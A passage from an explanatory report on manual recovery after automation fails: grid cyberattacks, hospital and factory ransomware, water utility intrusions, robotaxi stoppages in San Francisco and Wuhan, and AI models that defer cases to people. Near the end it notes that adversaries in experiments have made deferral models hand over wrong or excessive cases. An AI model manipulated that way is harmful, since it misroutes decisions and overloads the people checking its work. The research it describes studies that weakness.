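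The staff in Poland manually restored the automation instead of running the turbine by hand. This fallback required recent backups and someone who knew how to load them, whereas crews in Ukraine needed to know how to operate a breaker at a substation.

Because of their wrong diagnosis, the staff spent more than two and a half hours repairing controllers while the attackers were still in the plant's network. The attackers stayed until about 10:10 am and could have stopped the controllers again, but luckily did not. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, so investigators had to work backwards from the effects with much of the evidence missing, and the investigation took more than three months. The plant had reported the incident for information only, but CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day.

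Blaming the staff for this would be harsh, because contractors do make mistakes and restoring the plant was more urgent than preserving evidence. Like the pilots who treated a frozen flight computer as a routine fault, they got the immediate response right without knowing the cause. But the same routine response could have been wrong in Kyiv if the attackers had disabled the relays.

### What people could still see, reach and operate

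| Attack | See | Reach | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Only the attack itself, until staff shut the system down; fewer calls from customers | More than 50 substations, by road | Breakers by hand, for months |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Unclear from public accounts | One substation | Breakers by hand, with relays working |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Distribution companies received no readings | At least 30 substations, normally unstaffed | No remote control, but generators kept running |
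| Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A stopped turbine, with a misleading explanation at hand | Equipment on the same site | Controllers, once staff had reset them |

The attackers were good at disabling monitoring and remote control. They did not stop anyone from reaching the equipment, and crews in Ukraine could still operate the breakers on site. Recovery in all of these cases depended on physical access and the time to use it, and a driver or pilot would have neither.

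The grid around the affected area also stayed up each time. UC Santa Cruz explains that attacks like those in Ukraine require operators to fix a local problem and reconnect to the main system. Alvaro Cardenas, who advised the university's study, warns that an attack that collapsed a whole grid could leave a country without power for several days. After such a collapse, crews would have no live network to reconnect to. Manual recovery has worked well so far, but every case has been a local failure, so this record may not predict how well it would work after a larger one.

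### Would a grid with fewer field crews have recovered as fast?

The three Ukrainian companies attacked in 2015 had modern remote control as well as staff who could work without it. Their quick recovery is therefore only partly explained by the idea that Ukraine's grid was old-fashioned and its staff were used to working without computers. SANS and E-ISAC thought the companies were particularly interesting targets because they had automated so much that attackers could open breakers at many substations remotely. A company can evidently have both automation and staff who can work without it, but it has to keep paying those staff after the automation has made them look unnecessary.

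A 2020 Idaho National Laboratory case study, written to teach utilities how to plan for attacks, describes an electricity company in the fictional country of Baltavia. The company has cut staff to save money, so it can send crews to only a few substations at a time, and each visit takes at least three hours including travel. The scenario is not evidence about real companies, but the three-hour figure can be used for rough estimates.

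Suppose that *S* substations need a visit, that the company has *C* crews, and that each visit takes *t* hours. The last substation gets its power back after about

(*S* / *C*) × *t* hours, with *S* / *C* rounded up.

For 50 substations and three hours a visit, the results are:

| Crews | Last substation restored | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 10 | 15 hours | 9 hours |
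| 5 | 30 hours | 16.5 hours |

With 25 crews, the company matches the six hours that Ukraine needed, but with five, some customers spend a winter night and the next day without power. Loss of skill also lengthens each visit. If ten out-of-practice crews take four and a half hours at each site, the last substation waits 22.5 hours. By contrast, a company with only one substation to visit, as in Kyiv in 2016, needs only one crew, so staff cuts might not affect its recovery. Small attacks and ordinary faults therefore won't reveal that a company has too few crews.

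The calculation is crude. Real crews would go first to the substations that serve the most people, and some sites are close together. A well-connected grid can also supply an area by another route, so some substations don't need an urgent visit. Baltavia's transmission network, for example, is a ring, so it can lose any one substation without cutting off the others. But the calculation also assumes that crews know where to go. The attack on the telephones in 2015 made that harder, and sending a crew to the wrong place causes more delay when a company has few crews.

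A highly automated company might do better to restore its automation than to replace it with people. The Polish heat and power plant restored its automation quickly, and one engineer with a good backup may accomplish as much as several crews. But this works only if the equipment can still accept the backup, as the controllers at the Polish plant could. In Ukraine, the attackers damaged devices so badly that even the manufacturer could not repair them. Spare equipment would have helped there, although someone would still have had to install it at each site.

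People cite Ukraine with more confidence than the evidence on crews supports. Lee and Conway know the case as well as anyone outside the companies, but their view that manual knowledge made the difference is a judgement about one event. Both also worked on the SANS and E-ISAC report, so their account and the report's are not independent. There is no public case of the same attack hitting two companies with different numbers of crews, and at the Polish farms nobody had to restore any power. Unless there is another attack, exercises are the most likely source of better figures.

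Even 25 crews might not be enough for the months of manual operation that followed the first night in Ukraine. A company can call in off-duty staff or borrow crews for six hours, but doing so for months would be much harder. It can also borrow crews only if neighbouring companies can spare them, and the attackers in 2015 had broken into six distribution companies, according to Whitehead and colleagues, although only three lost power.

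## What happens when hospitals, factories and water utilities return to manual work?

The Ukrainian power companies still needed crews to work breakers by hand months after they restored power. Hospitals and factories have a similar problem when criminals use *ransomware*, malicious software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. Their staff usually have far more time to react than a driver does, but manual work is slower and may have to continue for weeks.

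### What a hospital loses

On 8 May 2024, Ascension, a Catholic chain with about 140 US hospitals, discovered an intruder on its network and took many of its systems offline. Staff could no longer see patients' histories, allergies, medications or live test results (Michigan Public, 2024). They also lost access to some telephones and to the systems for ordering tests and drugs.

Hospital computers catch mistakes as well as store information. Before giving a drug, a nurse normally scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns of a mismatch. WUWF's *Cyberattack led to harrowing lapses at Ascension hospitals, clinicians say* (2024) describes two near misses in Wichita, Kansas. Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse, nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug when she could not scan it. Marvin Ruckle, who looks after newborns at another hospital in the city, nearly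 gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing.

Test results also reach staff more slowly on paper. A nurse who would normally get an immediate alert might not see a new result for hours, according to The Star's *Fallout from cyberattack at Ascension Hospitals persists, causing delays in patient care* (2024). In Baltimore, a laboratory misplaced a baby's blood culture for almost four hours and nearly threw it away.

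Some hospitals lose monitoring too. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes an Alabama hospital whose staff could not monitor fetal heartbeats for eight days in 2019. A mother sued, alleging that her baby died because staff missed signs of distress that the monitoring would have shown. The case was apparently settled, which does not establish the cause of death.

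### Nurses who had never used paper

Connie Smith, a union leader at an Ascension hospital in Milwaukee, told WPR that many nurses had "never paper charted at all" (*Electronic health records go back online at Wisconsin Ascension hospitals*). Staff used old forms they found in drawers. *Hard Reboot* (Diavolo, 2024), an article for a nurses' union magazine, describes how veteran nurses in Wichita improvised a crash course for newer colleagues on the first day. Nichol Horvat, a nurse in Baltimore, told The Baltimore Banner that she had never used a fax machine. For the next four weeks, she and her colleagues printed a list of their patients' medications every shift and faxed it to the pharmacy.

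These accounts support Bainbridge's worry about skills that later generations never acquire. But a hospital can also lose its manual system while it still employs people who remember how to use it. Watson had used paper charts for about half her career and said that working on paper after the attack was "by no means the same". The hospital no longer had its old ways of getting paper orders to other departments quickly. In KCUR's *3 weeks into Ascension cyberattack, Kansas nurses raise patient safety concerns* (2024), nurses said they were short of carbon-copy forms and fax machines.

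The outage also lasted much longer than anyone had practised for. Horvat's training covered outages of a few hours. John Clark, a pharmacy manager at the University of Michigan's health system, told reporters that most emergency plans he had seen covered one to three days. Ascension said that its staff had trained for such disruptions, but it did not restore electronic records across its network until 14 June, 37 days after the attack.

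A long outage is harder to manage than a short one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose nurses' normal duties fill 80% of their working time, and using paper makes everything take 50% longer. The same duties now need 120% of their time (0.8 × 1.5). Nurses can stay late for a day or two, but over five weeks the hospital has to find a fifth more staff time, treat about 17% fewer patients (1 − 1/1.2), or let nurses skip some of the work. The Wichita nurses asked for more staff, but Ruckle's supervisor told him that too few nurses were willing to take extra shifts. In Maryland, one in four hospital nursing posts was already vacant.

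Many of the nurses who spoke publicly belonged to unions that were in dispute with Ascension over staffing, and privacy law prevented reporters from checking patients' records. The most serious allegation, that a woman died after staff waited four hours for lab results that never came, came from an anonymous nurse. In late May, Watson and Ruckle said they knew of no patient harmed by the outage. Still, nurses in several states described the same problems, and Ascension's statements that care remained safe are no easier to check.

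### Did more patients die?

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It links a database of US ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

A simple comparison of death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because attacked hospitals turn ambulances away and so treat different patients. The researchers therefore looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Such patients tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so the calculation has three steps:

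1. At the attacked hospitals, compare deaths among patients who were there when the attack began with deaths among patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks.
2. Make the same comparison, for the same dates, at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state.
3. Subtract the second difference from the first. What remains is the estimated effect of the attack.

Neprash and colleagues found 12.7 extra deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients, a 34% increase on the average of about 37. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21 extra deaths. When they instead used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, they found 14.0 extra deaths, a 38% increase. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of 59 studies, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put the total at 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare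 patients over the six years, or about one a month.

The estimate is less certain than the percentages make it seem. Without the two largest attacks, the main figure falls only to 11.5 extra deaths per 1,000, but the confidence interval then just includes zero. The earlier draft put the increase at 7.7, so the result depends noticeably on how the researchers set up the analysis. The draft also reported no increase in deaths within 30 days. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the effect may be too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over 30 days.

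Even if the increase in deaths is real, the switch to paper explains only part of it. According to the draft, hospitals' Medicare revenue from imaging such as X-rays and scans fell by 44% in the first week, and practice with paper charts cannot replace a scan. But a shortage of staff relative to patients does not easily explain the deaths. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient numbers fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. The number of clinicians providing care did not change, so each had fewer patients on average, though each patient probably took more work.

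Other studies have mixed results. One by Zhao and colleagues, as described by Straw and colleagues, found no difference in mortality between years with and without an attack. This is weak evidence of safety, because even a 34% increase lasting four weeks would raise a whole year's death rate by less than 3%. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality in 2017 at English hospitals hit by WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that year. Such a short disruption seems unlikely to have caused this, and the affected hospitals may have differed in other ways. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions per day, a modest drop in activity.

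An attack on one hospital may also harm patients at others nearby. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Neprash and colleagues found no increase in deaths among people who were already in neighbouring hospitals. The findings are compatible because crowding and diverted ambulances matter most to people who have just arrived and need help within minutes.

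Researchers probably miss some harm altogether. Staff usually report medical errors through the same computer system that the attack has disabled.

### Norsk Hydro

The aluminium producer Norsk Hydro had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries when ransomware hit it on 19 March 2019. The company shut down its network to stop the ransomware from spreading. Its information security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, and its head of communication, Halvor Molland, later described the incident in *Ransomware taught key lessons*, from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority.

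Most factories could keep running at first because their production equipment did not depend directly on the company's shared computer platform. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, and could not continue for long without knowing what to make. Workers searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer information. The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium carried on almost as normal because a sales manager who distrusted the computers had printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a binder.

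Two days after the attack, Hydro reported very different conditions across its businesses. Energy and raw material mining and refining were running normally. Primary Metal, which makes the aluminium, was also producing at its normal rate but with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which pushes heated metal through shaped tools called dies to make parts such as window frames, was at about half capacity.

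The difference probably reflects how much information each business needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, while extrusion plants make thousands of different parts to order. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* says that Hydro had more than 50,000 dies and used software to show workers which one to take off the shelf. At Hydro's plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, managers bought printers and paper from a local shop, and salespeople carried printed orders to the factory floor.

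Molland also said the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that none of its current employees had ever run them by hand. Retired workers came back and offered to help. Accounts differ on what they contributed. Molland emphasised their knowledge of the machines. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, mentioned their familiarity with the old paper system, and BloombergQuint found pensioners at one Norwegian plant printing and sorting orders. Molland thought headlines about pensioners saving the company went too far.

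About a week after the attack, Extruded Solutions was back to 70–80% of normal production, but Building Systems was still at around 20%, according to TWinFM. Molland said that for six to eight weeks, most of the group had to work as though it had thrown away its computers. Hydro put the total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $90 million at the time. The first week accounted for around two fifths of that, based on Hydro's earlier estimate of 300–350 million kroner, reported in Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M*.

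Molland concluded that some factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. This is the company's own account, and Briggs wrote for Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, so both had reason to present the response favourably. But the admission that nobody knew how to run the machines is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

### Water utilities

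An attack on 27 July 2026 cut off remote monitoring of the water and sewer systems in Alpena Township, Michigan, which has about 9,100 residents. Service continued safely. The company that runs the systems had to reprogram controllers at several sites and had restored monitoring by late August, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township restores monitoring after cyberattack*.

In Alpena, the network only monitored the equipment, so the pumps could run without it. Other customers of the same monitoring company also used the network to control water treatment, and the attack affected them more severely. On the same day, the water utility in Coweta County, Georgia, lost communication with one of its controllers. DysruptionHub dated 13 incidents in at least seven states to the same few days. Michigan officials said nine municipal systems had reported similar activity and that all kept operating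 safely.

Water systems tolerate manual work partly because they store water. A tank that holds a day's supply gives staff hours to discover that a pump has stopped. A simple local control can also start the pump whenever the water level drops, without instructions from elsewhere. Staff then only need to visit each site often enough to catch a fault before the tank runs dry.

Suppose that a utility has *N* sites, that each can safely run unchecked for *B* hours, and that a visit takes *v* hours including travel. The number of people who must be on duty at any time, day and night, is about

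*N* × *v* / *B*.

If a water utility has 15 sites, each visit takes 45 minutes and each site can safely go 24 hours between visits, one person could do the rounds in about half of each day. If every site had to be checked every two hours, the utility would need six people on duty around the clock. A hospital is in a much worse position, because some patients need attention every few minutes and a mistake with a drug may be irreversible.

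Local controls protect the water supply only as long as they work properly. MITRE ATT&CK records that some utilities lost control of water towers and of the stations that pump sewage uphill in the July attacks. It also records that attackers in another 2026 campaign altered the instructions in controllers and what operators saw on their screens. Staff in that position cannot safely leave a site unattended for a day. Some industrial processes also lack a simple backup like a full tank. An attack on a German steel mill that the authorities reported in 2014 led to the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace and massive damage.

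### How long people can keep going

The times before harm in this table are rough estimates, since none of these organisations measured them.

| Case | Time before harm | Staff needed | Did manual equipment still exist? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascension, 2024 | Minutes to hours | More nurses, and colleagues who knew paper charting | In part: old forms, but too few fax machines and carbon copies | About five weeks for records |
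| Hydro's extrusion plants, 2019 | Days, mostly in late orders | People to carry orders, and some who could run machines by hand | On some machines | Six to eight weeks for most of the group |
| Alpena Township, 2026 | Probably hours to days | People to visit sites and reprogram controllers | Yes | About a month at most |

Manual operation can last much longer than this. In Control Global's *What would a cyber attack mean to control system recovery*, control systems specialist Joe Weiss described a US utility that worked manually for about four months, with staff stationed at its substations. Weiss also quoted Ray Parks, formerly of Sandia National Laboratories, who had assessed power plants and refineries. Every one claimed to have a manual backup plan, but when Parks asked who would stand where, or when staff had last tested the plan, the plan turned out to be "a sham". These are two consultants'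 accounts from 2016, but they fit well with what the Ascension nurses said about obsolete forms and missing fax machines.

A long outage wears people down. Horvat and her colleagues worked 12 or 13 hours at a time on high alert, and Diavolo reports that managers sometimes replaced a new procedure the day after nurses had learned it. But organisations have time to learn, unlike a driver in a four-second emergency. Hydro raised production in its worst-hit business from about half to at least 70% within a week, although restored systems may account for part of the increase.

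Returning to the computers also carries risks, because staff must still enter the notes made on paper. A clinician who relies on the restored record before that is done may miss a drug that a patient received during the outage. When Ascension restored its electronic records, it warned that patients might temporarily be unable to see information from the weeks on paper while staff updated the online portal.

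### What the attackers wanted

Ransomware attacks on hospitals and factories mostly belong to class (a), where people rescue the operation. Extortionists make money from the outage itself. They gain if manual work goes badly, because the victim is then more likely to pay. The security expert Josh Corman told reporters that hospitals became the top target partly because "they'll pay". But the attackers do not need to plan for a tired nurse to misread a dose. A death would probably bring them more police attention and no more money.

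Neprash and colleagues also found no sign that the criminals waited for hospitals to be at their weakest. None of the measures they tested from the week before an attack, including admissions, emergency visits and death rates, predicted when it came. Weekly figures cannot show whether the criminals preferred nights or weekends, when fewer staff are on duty. But if the timing was otherwise close to random, the estimated increase in deaths is an average over good and bad weeks, and an attacker who chose a bad week could do more harm.

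The water attacks are harder to classify. The attackers locked operators out of their controllers, much as in Ukraine in 2015, which suggests class (b). But the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency did not name a culprit, so it is difficult to say whether the attackers wanted to interrupt the water supply, frighten the public or just show that they could get in.

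## What happens when a whole fleet asks for human help at once?

A small water utility can look after many sites because a full tank gives its staff hours to reach each one. Robotaxi companies also rely on a few people to support many machines, but a car waiting at a junction needs an answer within seconds. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped on the streets of San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Both were accidents, and in both cities people who needed help had trouble reaching anyone at the company.

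### How remote assistance works

In *remote assistance*, a distant person advises an automated vehicle, which does the driving itself. When the vehicle encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and the person looks at the scene and confirms the vehicle's plan or suggests another.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can give advice but cannot steer or brake. It said a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

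Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Markey that its agents do not watch particular cars. A request goes to any free agent with the right training, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and it usually resolves the problem itself before the agent answers.

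An agent who picks up a request has not been following that car, so they have to work out the scene from scratch and can get it wrong. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not do so in this case.

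All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their cars ask for help, and the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked the national road safety regulator to investigate.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and the city advised residents to stay home.

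Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The following week, Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

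Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline of the outage. Some traffic signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

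Waymo's phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the fire department's deputy chief of operations, Patrick Rabbitt, told city supervisors that firefighters cannot always get through to Waymo, and that when they do, remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car. A company spokesperson said that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars during the blackout, and that first responders had moved two.

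SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The blackout that led the cars to ask for help also gave the emergency services more to do and jammed the roads they needed. Most accidental failures don't come at such a bad moment, but one that shares its cause with an emergency can be nearly as badly timed as an attack.

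### What the two best-known figures count

Waymo's filing shows that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. A total of 829 cars operated there that day, so the average was nearly two stops per car. KQED wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck, and SFCTA used a similar figure, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, correctly reported nearly 1,600 "vehicle stoppages".

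More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves about 60 cars for people to retrieve, which fits the figure from the hearing. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals the cars crossed. The automation worked most of the time, but the remaining cases were enough to block streets.

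KQED also wrote that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 as the number on duty worldwide at any given time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take roughly 300 employees working 40 hours a week.

Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles is one for every 43, although some of those vehicles will be parked or charging. The figure dates from February 2026, about eight weeks after the blackout, so the number of agents on duty that evening may have been different. Some agents may not have been able to answer a question about a dark signal, because Waymo certifies them separately for each type of request.

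### How the queue grows

A service with plenty of staff can fall behind within minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can clear 140 requests a minute, so a backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than that.

On an ordinary evening, 50 requests arrive every minute. As long as the cars' problems are unrelated, that number will hardly ever rise above 80 by chance. Most of the agents are free at any moment, and nearly every car gets an immediate answer. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that the company has too many agents.

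A blackout then raises the number of requests to 200 a minute. The agents still clear only 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 600/140 minutes, or a little over four. More generally, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the agents clear *c*, then a request that arrives *t* minutes into the surge waits about

(*a* / *c* − 1) × *t* minutes, as long as *a* is greater than *c*.

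After an hour at the same rate, the wait is nearly 26 minutes. The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 100 a minute after the first ten minutes, the agents shorten the queue by only 40 requests a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

| Ten minutes into the surge | Arriving per minute | Cleared per minute | Queue | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 30 seconds a request | 200 | 140 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
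| 70 agents, 45 seconds a request | 200 | 93 | 1,067 | 11.4 minutes |
| 90 agents, 30 seconds a request | 200 | 180 | 200 | 1.1 minutes |
| 70 agents, half as many requests | 100 | 140 | None | Almost none |

The agents in this example are as skilled during the blackout as before it. They fail because there are too few of them to handle the requests in the time available. If they take just 15 seconds longer over each request, perhaps because the streets are dark and crowded, the wait becomes more than two and a half times as long.

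This calculation is for planning staff levels, and it simplifies what happens on real streets. A car waiting for an answer cannot request help with the next junction, so the queue can never be longer than the number of cars on the road. But a stopped car gets in the way of others, which may then need help too.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking one another. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while the one in front is still waiting. Smith suggested that certain cars might need help first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. He also thought that the industry handles requests poorly when they exceed its capacity, and that this could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

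Smith was speculating, and he also suggested that the mobile network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later account supports the overload explanation. That account comes only from the company, but it is consistent with nearly all the cars eventually driving on.

He also questioned whether such cars count as level 4, the level at which the car itself is the fallback. He argued that level 3 might better describe a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane until a person replies.

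### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu. A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 had stopped. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured.

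Some passengers reached a person more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays the account of a passenger whose screen said staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, and someone answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the call was disconnected every time. It took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

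Staff who did answer could not always help. One customer service representative told a reporter that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could only look into a problem with the vehicle's number, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A company that handles each call as a separate case may be slow to notice that a hundred callers have the same problem.

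The only official explanation is the preliminary one police gave at the time, a "system failure". According to a commentary on the same Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were as a safety measure. That would explain why so many stopped together, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it. In early April a city transport official said the authorities would publish their findings. As of FintecDaily's September report, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

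If the commentary is right, the failure in Wuhan was different from the one in San Francisco. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could reach the agents, but there were too few agents to answer them quickly. In Wuhan, the cars would have lost their connection, so no number of agents could have advised them, and the burden would have fallen on customer service, road crews and the police.

Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported in April that China had stopped issuing licences for driverless vehicles. Without them, companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three national agencies also told local governments to review their robotaxi programmes, and Baidu's service in Wuhan stayed suspended.

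Regulators finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early August, passengers could hail Baidu's cars in some outer districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest streets. In the Caidian district, people could place an order but no car accepted it for a long time, according to social media posts relayed by FintecDaily.

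Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that in the same month China released its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Chinese commentary describes a draft from June that requires a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. Such a rule would cover both incidents, because the car gets no answer whether the agent is overloaded or the connection is dead.

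### Deliberate interference

Nothing public suggests that anyone caused either stoppage on purpose, but protesters and pranksters have already interfered with robotaxis. In Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators vandalised and burned at least six Waymo cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo suspended its service downtown and paused it again during later protests. These attacks are evidence that some people are willing to act against a fleet, but they are little guide to how well remote assistance would hold up, because burning a car does not depend on anyone answering a request for help.

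### Fewer questions, more staff and faster answers

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives cars there enough context to cross most dark junctions without a confirmation. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the San Francisco hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can step in before a long queue forms.

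This is probably the most effective of the changes. In the invented example, halving the number of requests removed the queue, while adding 20 agents only slowed its growth. But the instruction addresses a problem Waymo has already met, and an earthquake or a flood could prompt questions that no instruction covers yet. The instruction also needs a working connection to reach the cars, and a mistake in it would affect every car in the area. The confirmations presumably prevented some errors, so the company is giving up a little safety at each junction to keep traffic moving.

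Extra staff can help with surges of any kind, if they arrive in time. Suppose 30 more agents log in ten minutes after the blackout begins, bringing the team to 100. They can then clear 200 requests a minute, which stops the queue from growing but leaves 600 requests waiting. Jain said that Waymo can add agents to match demand. However, Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, could not tell supervisors how many people it had added for this purpose. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

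A company can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis or bring in more staff if necessary. Waymo did something similar by suspending its service, but by then requests had been well above normal for almost an hour. Cars that are already stuck still need help after a company stops taking new passengers.

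AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds, starting on 1 July 2026. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, described the gap between that limit and the wait of nearly an hour as "massive". The law also provides for geofences, boundaries meant to keep automated cars away from emergency scenes, which could reduce the number of calls firefighters have to make. City departments asked Waymo to build their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing.

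The 30-second rule guarantees firefighters a conversation with an operator, but they may still have to move the car themselves if the operator cannot. The rule does not cover requests from passengers or from the cars themselves. In its January filing, Waymo opposed a required response time for passengers, arguing that its staffing needs will change as its cars become able to handle more situations without help. It asked the regulator to instead let companies describe the response times they expect.

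## Are AI models that pass hard cases to people open to the same weakness?

Other AI systems besides Waymo's cars also send their doubtful cases to people. In *deferral*, an AI model passes a case to a person instead of answering it. A hospital might let a model report on the chest X-rays that are easy for it and send the rest to a radiologist. The person takes control of one case at a time, while the model keeps working on the others.

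In experiments, adversaries have made such models hand over the wrong cases, or far too many cases. Most of these experiments used simulated experts, so they provide better evidence about the models than about how people would cope.

### How a model learns when to defer

The simplest rule is to defer to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule ignores how well the person would do. If an X-ray is so blurred that radiologists would also be guessing, passing it on takes up their time and gains little.

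*Learning to defer* takes the person's accuracy into account. Madras and colleagues first formalized it in 2018. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a model with a loss function that leads to the best deferral rule.

The standard formulation has a predictor, which produces the model's answer, and a rule that decides whether the model or the expert answers each case. Training tries to minimise a cost. If the model keeps a case, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the model defers, the cost is 1 if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed consultation cost *c* for the expert's time. Let *m* be the chance that the model gets a particular case wrong and *e* the chance that the expert does. Let *r* be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it does not. The expected cost of the case is

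(1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × (*e* + *c*)

and the best rule is to defer when *m* is greater than *e* + *c*.

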